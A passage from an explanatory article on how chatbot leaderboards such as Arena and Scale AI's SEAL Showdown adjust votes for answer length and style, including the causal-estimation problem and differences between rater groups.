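$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\left(s_A - s_B + \gamma\,\frac{L_A - L_B}{L_A + L_B} + \dots\right).$$

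Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the models' strengths, $\gamma$ is the weight on length, and the dots stand for the terms for headings, bold type and lists. Dividing by the total length makes a 20-token difference count for more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). Length had the largest effect of any style feature. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

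In 2025, Arena added controls for emoji and tone, which it calls *sentiment control*. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena made unadjusted scores the default on the search leaderboard in August 2025 because style had different effects there. In May 2026, it corrected several leaderboards for two biases in votes from converted chats, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns.

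Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that also controls for loading time. Slower answers won more often, perhaps because users took the wait as a sign of careful thought. Scale AI acknowledges that unobserved confounders could also explain this.

These adjustments estimate the weight of length from the votes and leave it out of the model's score, without assuming that length is worthless to voters. The score measures substance only if $\gamma$ is the causal effect of length, but longer answers may win because they contain more facts. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say they want to run randomised trials.

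Suppose that adding 100 words raises a response's log odds of winning by 0.2, but the regression estimates 0.4 because it includes the effect of the extra facts. (For simplicity, this example uses the difference in words without dividing by the total.) The length correction then subtracts 0.8 instead of 0.4 from the score of a model that writes 200 more words than its competitors. On the usual Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, the extra 0.4 equals about 69 points. Only 53 points separated the top seven models on Scale AI's leaderboard in September 2025.

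A leaderboard could avoid this error by randomly adding a length instruction in a small share of comparisons, estimating $\gamma$ from those, and using that value in the main regression. It would still need to account for differences between requests. In Arena's data, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the model to roast them.

Whether to adjust a score for style depends on what the score is for. Someone choosing a model that users will like may prefer the unadjusted score, because users will experience the style along with the substance. Comparing models on substance alone requires the adjustment, with a causal estimate of $\gamma$.

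### Differences between raters

If adding 100 words to an answer raises its rating by 2.5 points on average, every rater may like longer answers a little, or half the raters may rate them 6 points higher and the other half 1 point lower. In the second case, rewarding length would make the assistant worse for half of its users.

Separate estimates for groups of raters can reveal such differences, if the researcher names the groups before collecting ratings. A researcher who compares ten pairs of groups that don't really differ has about a 40% chance of finding at least one significant difference if the tests are independent. The report should give the difference between the groups with its own confidence interval, because an effect can be significant in one group but not another even when the two estimates are close. As in the comparison of informed and uninformed raters, 8,000 ratings would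 often be too few to detect a 2-point difference but easily enough to detect the 7-point difference above.

The groups should also rate answers to the same prompts, so that different prompts can't explain a difference in the effect of length. Using the same prompts also means that the instruction adds the same number of words on average for both groups.

Estimates for individuals are much less reliable. If a person rates ten responses of each kind, the standard error of their estimate is about 15 points per 100 words. A multilevel model, which analyses everyone's ratings together, can estimate how much people vary without needing a reliable estimate for each person. A developer who wants to adapt answers to individuals could start with what each person asks for, since PRISM participants who had requested shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings.

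Researchers should also describe who took part, so that others can judge whether the result applies to their own users. Scale AI reports that 88.6% of its raters had a college degree and that their median age was 31. Suppose 100 extra words were worth 1 point to graduates and 4 points to everyone else. The average would be about 1.3 points in Scale AI's sample and 2.5 in a population where half the people had degrees. Publishing a separate estimate for each group would let a developer recalculate the average for its own users, provided that the graduates and non-graduates in the study resembled those among its users.
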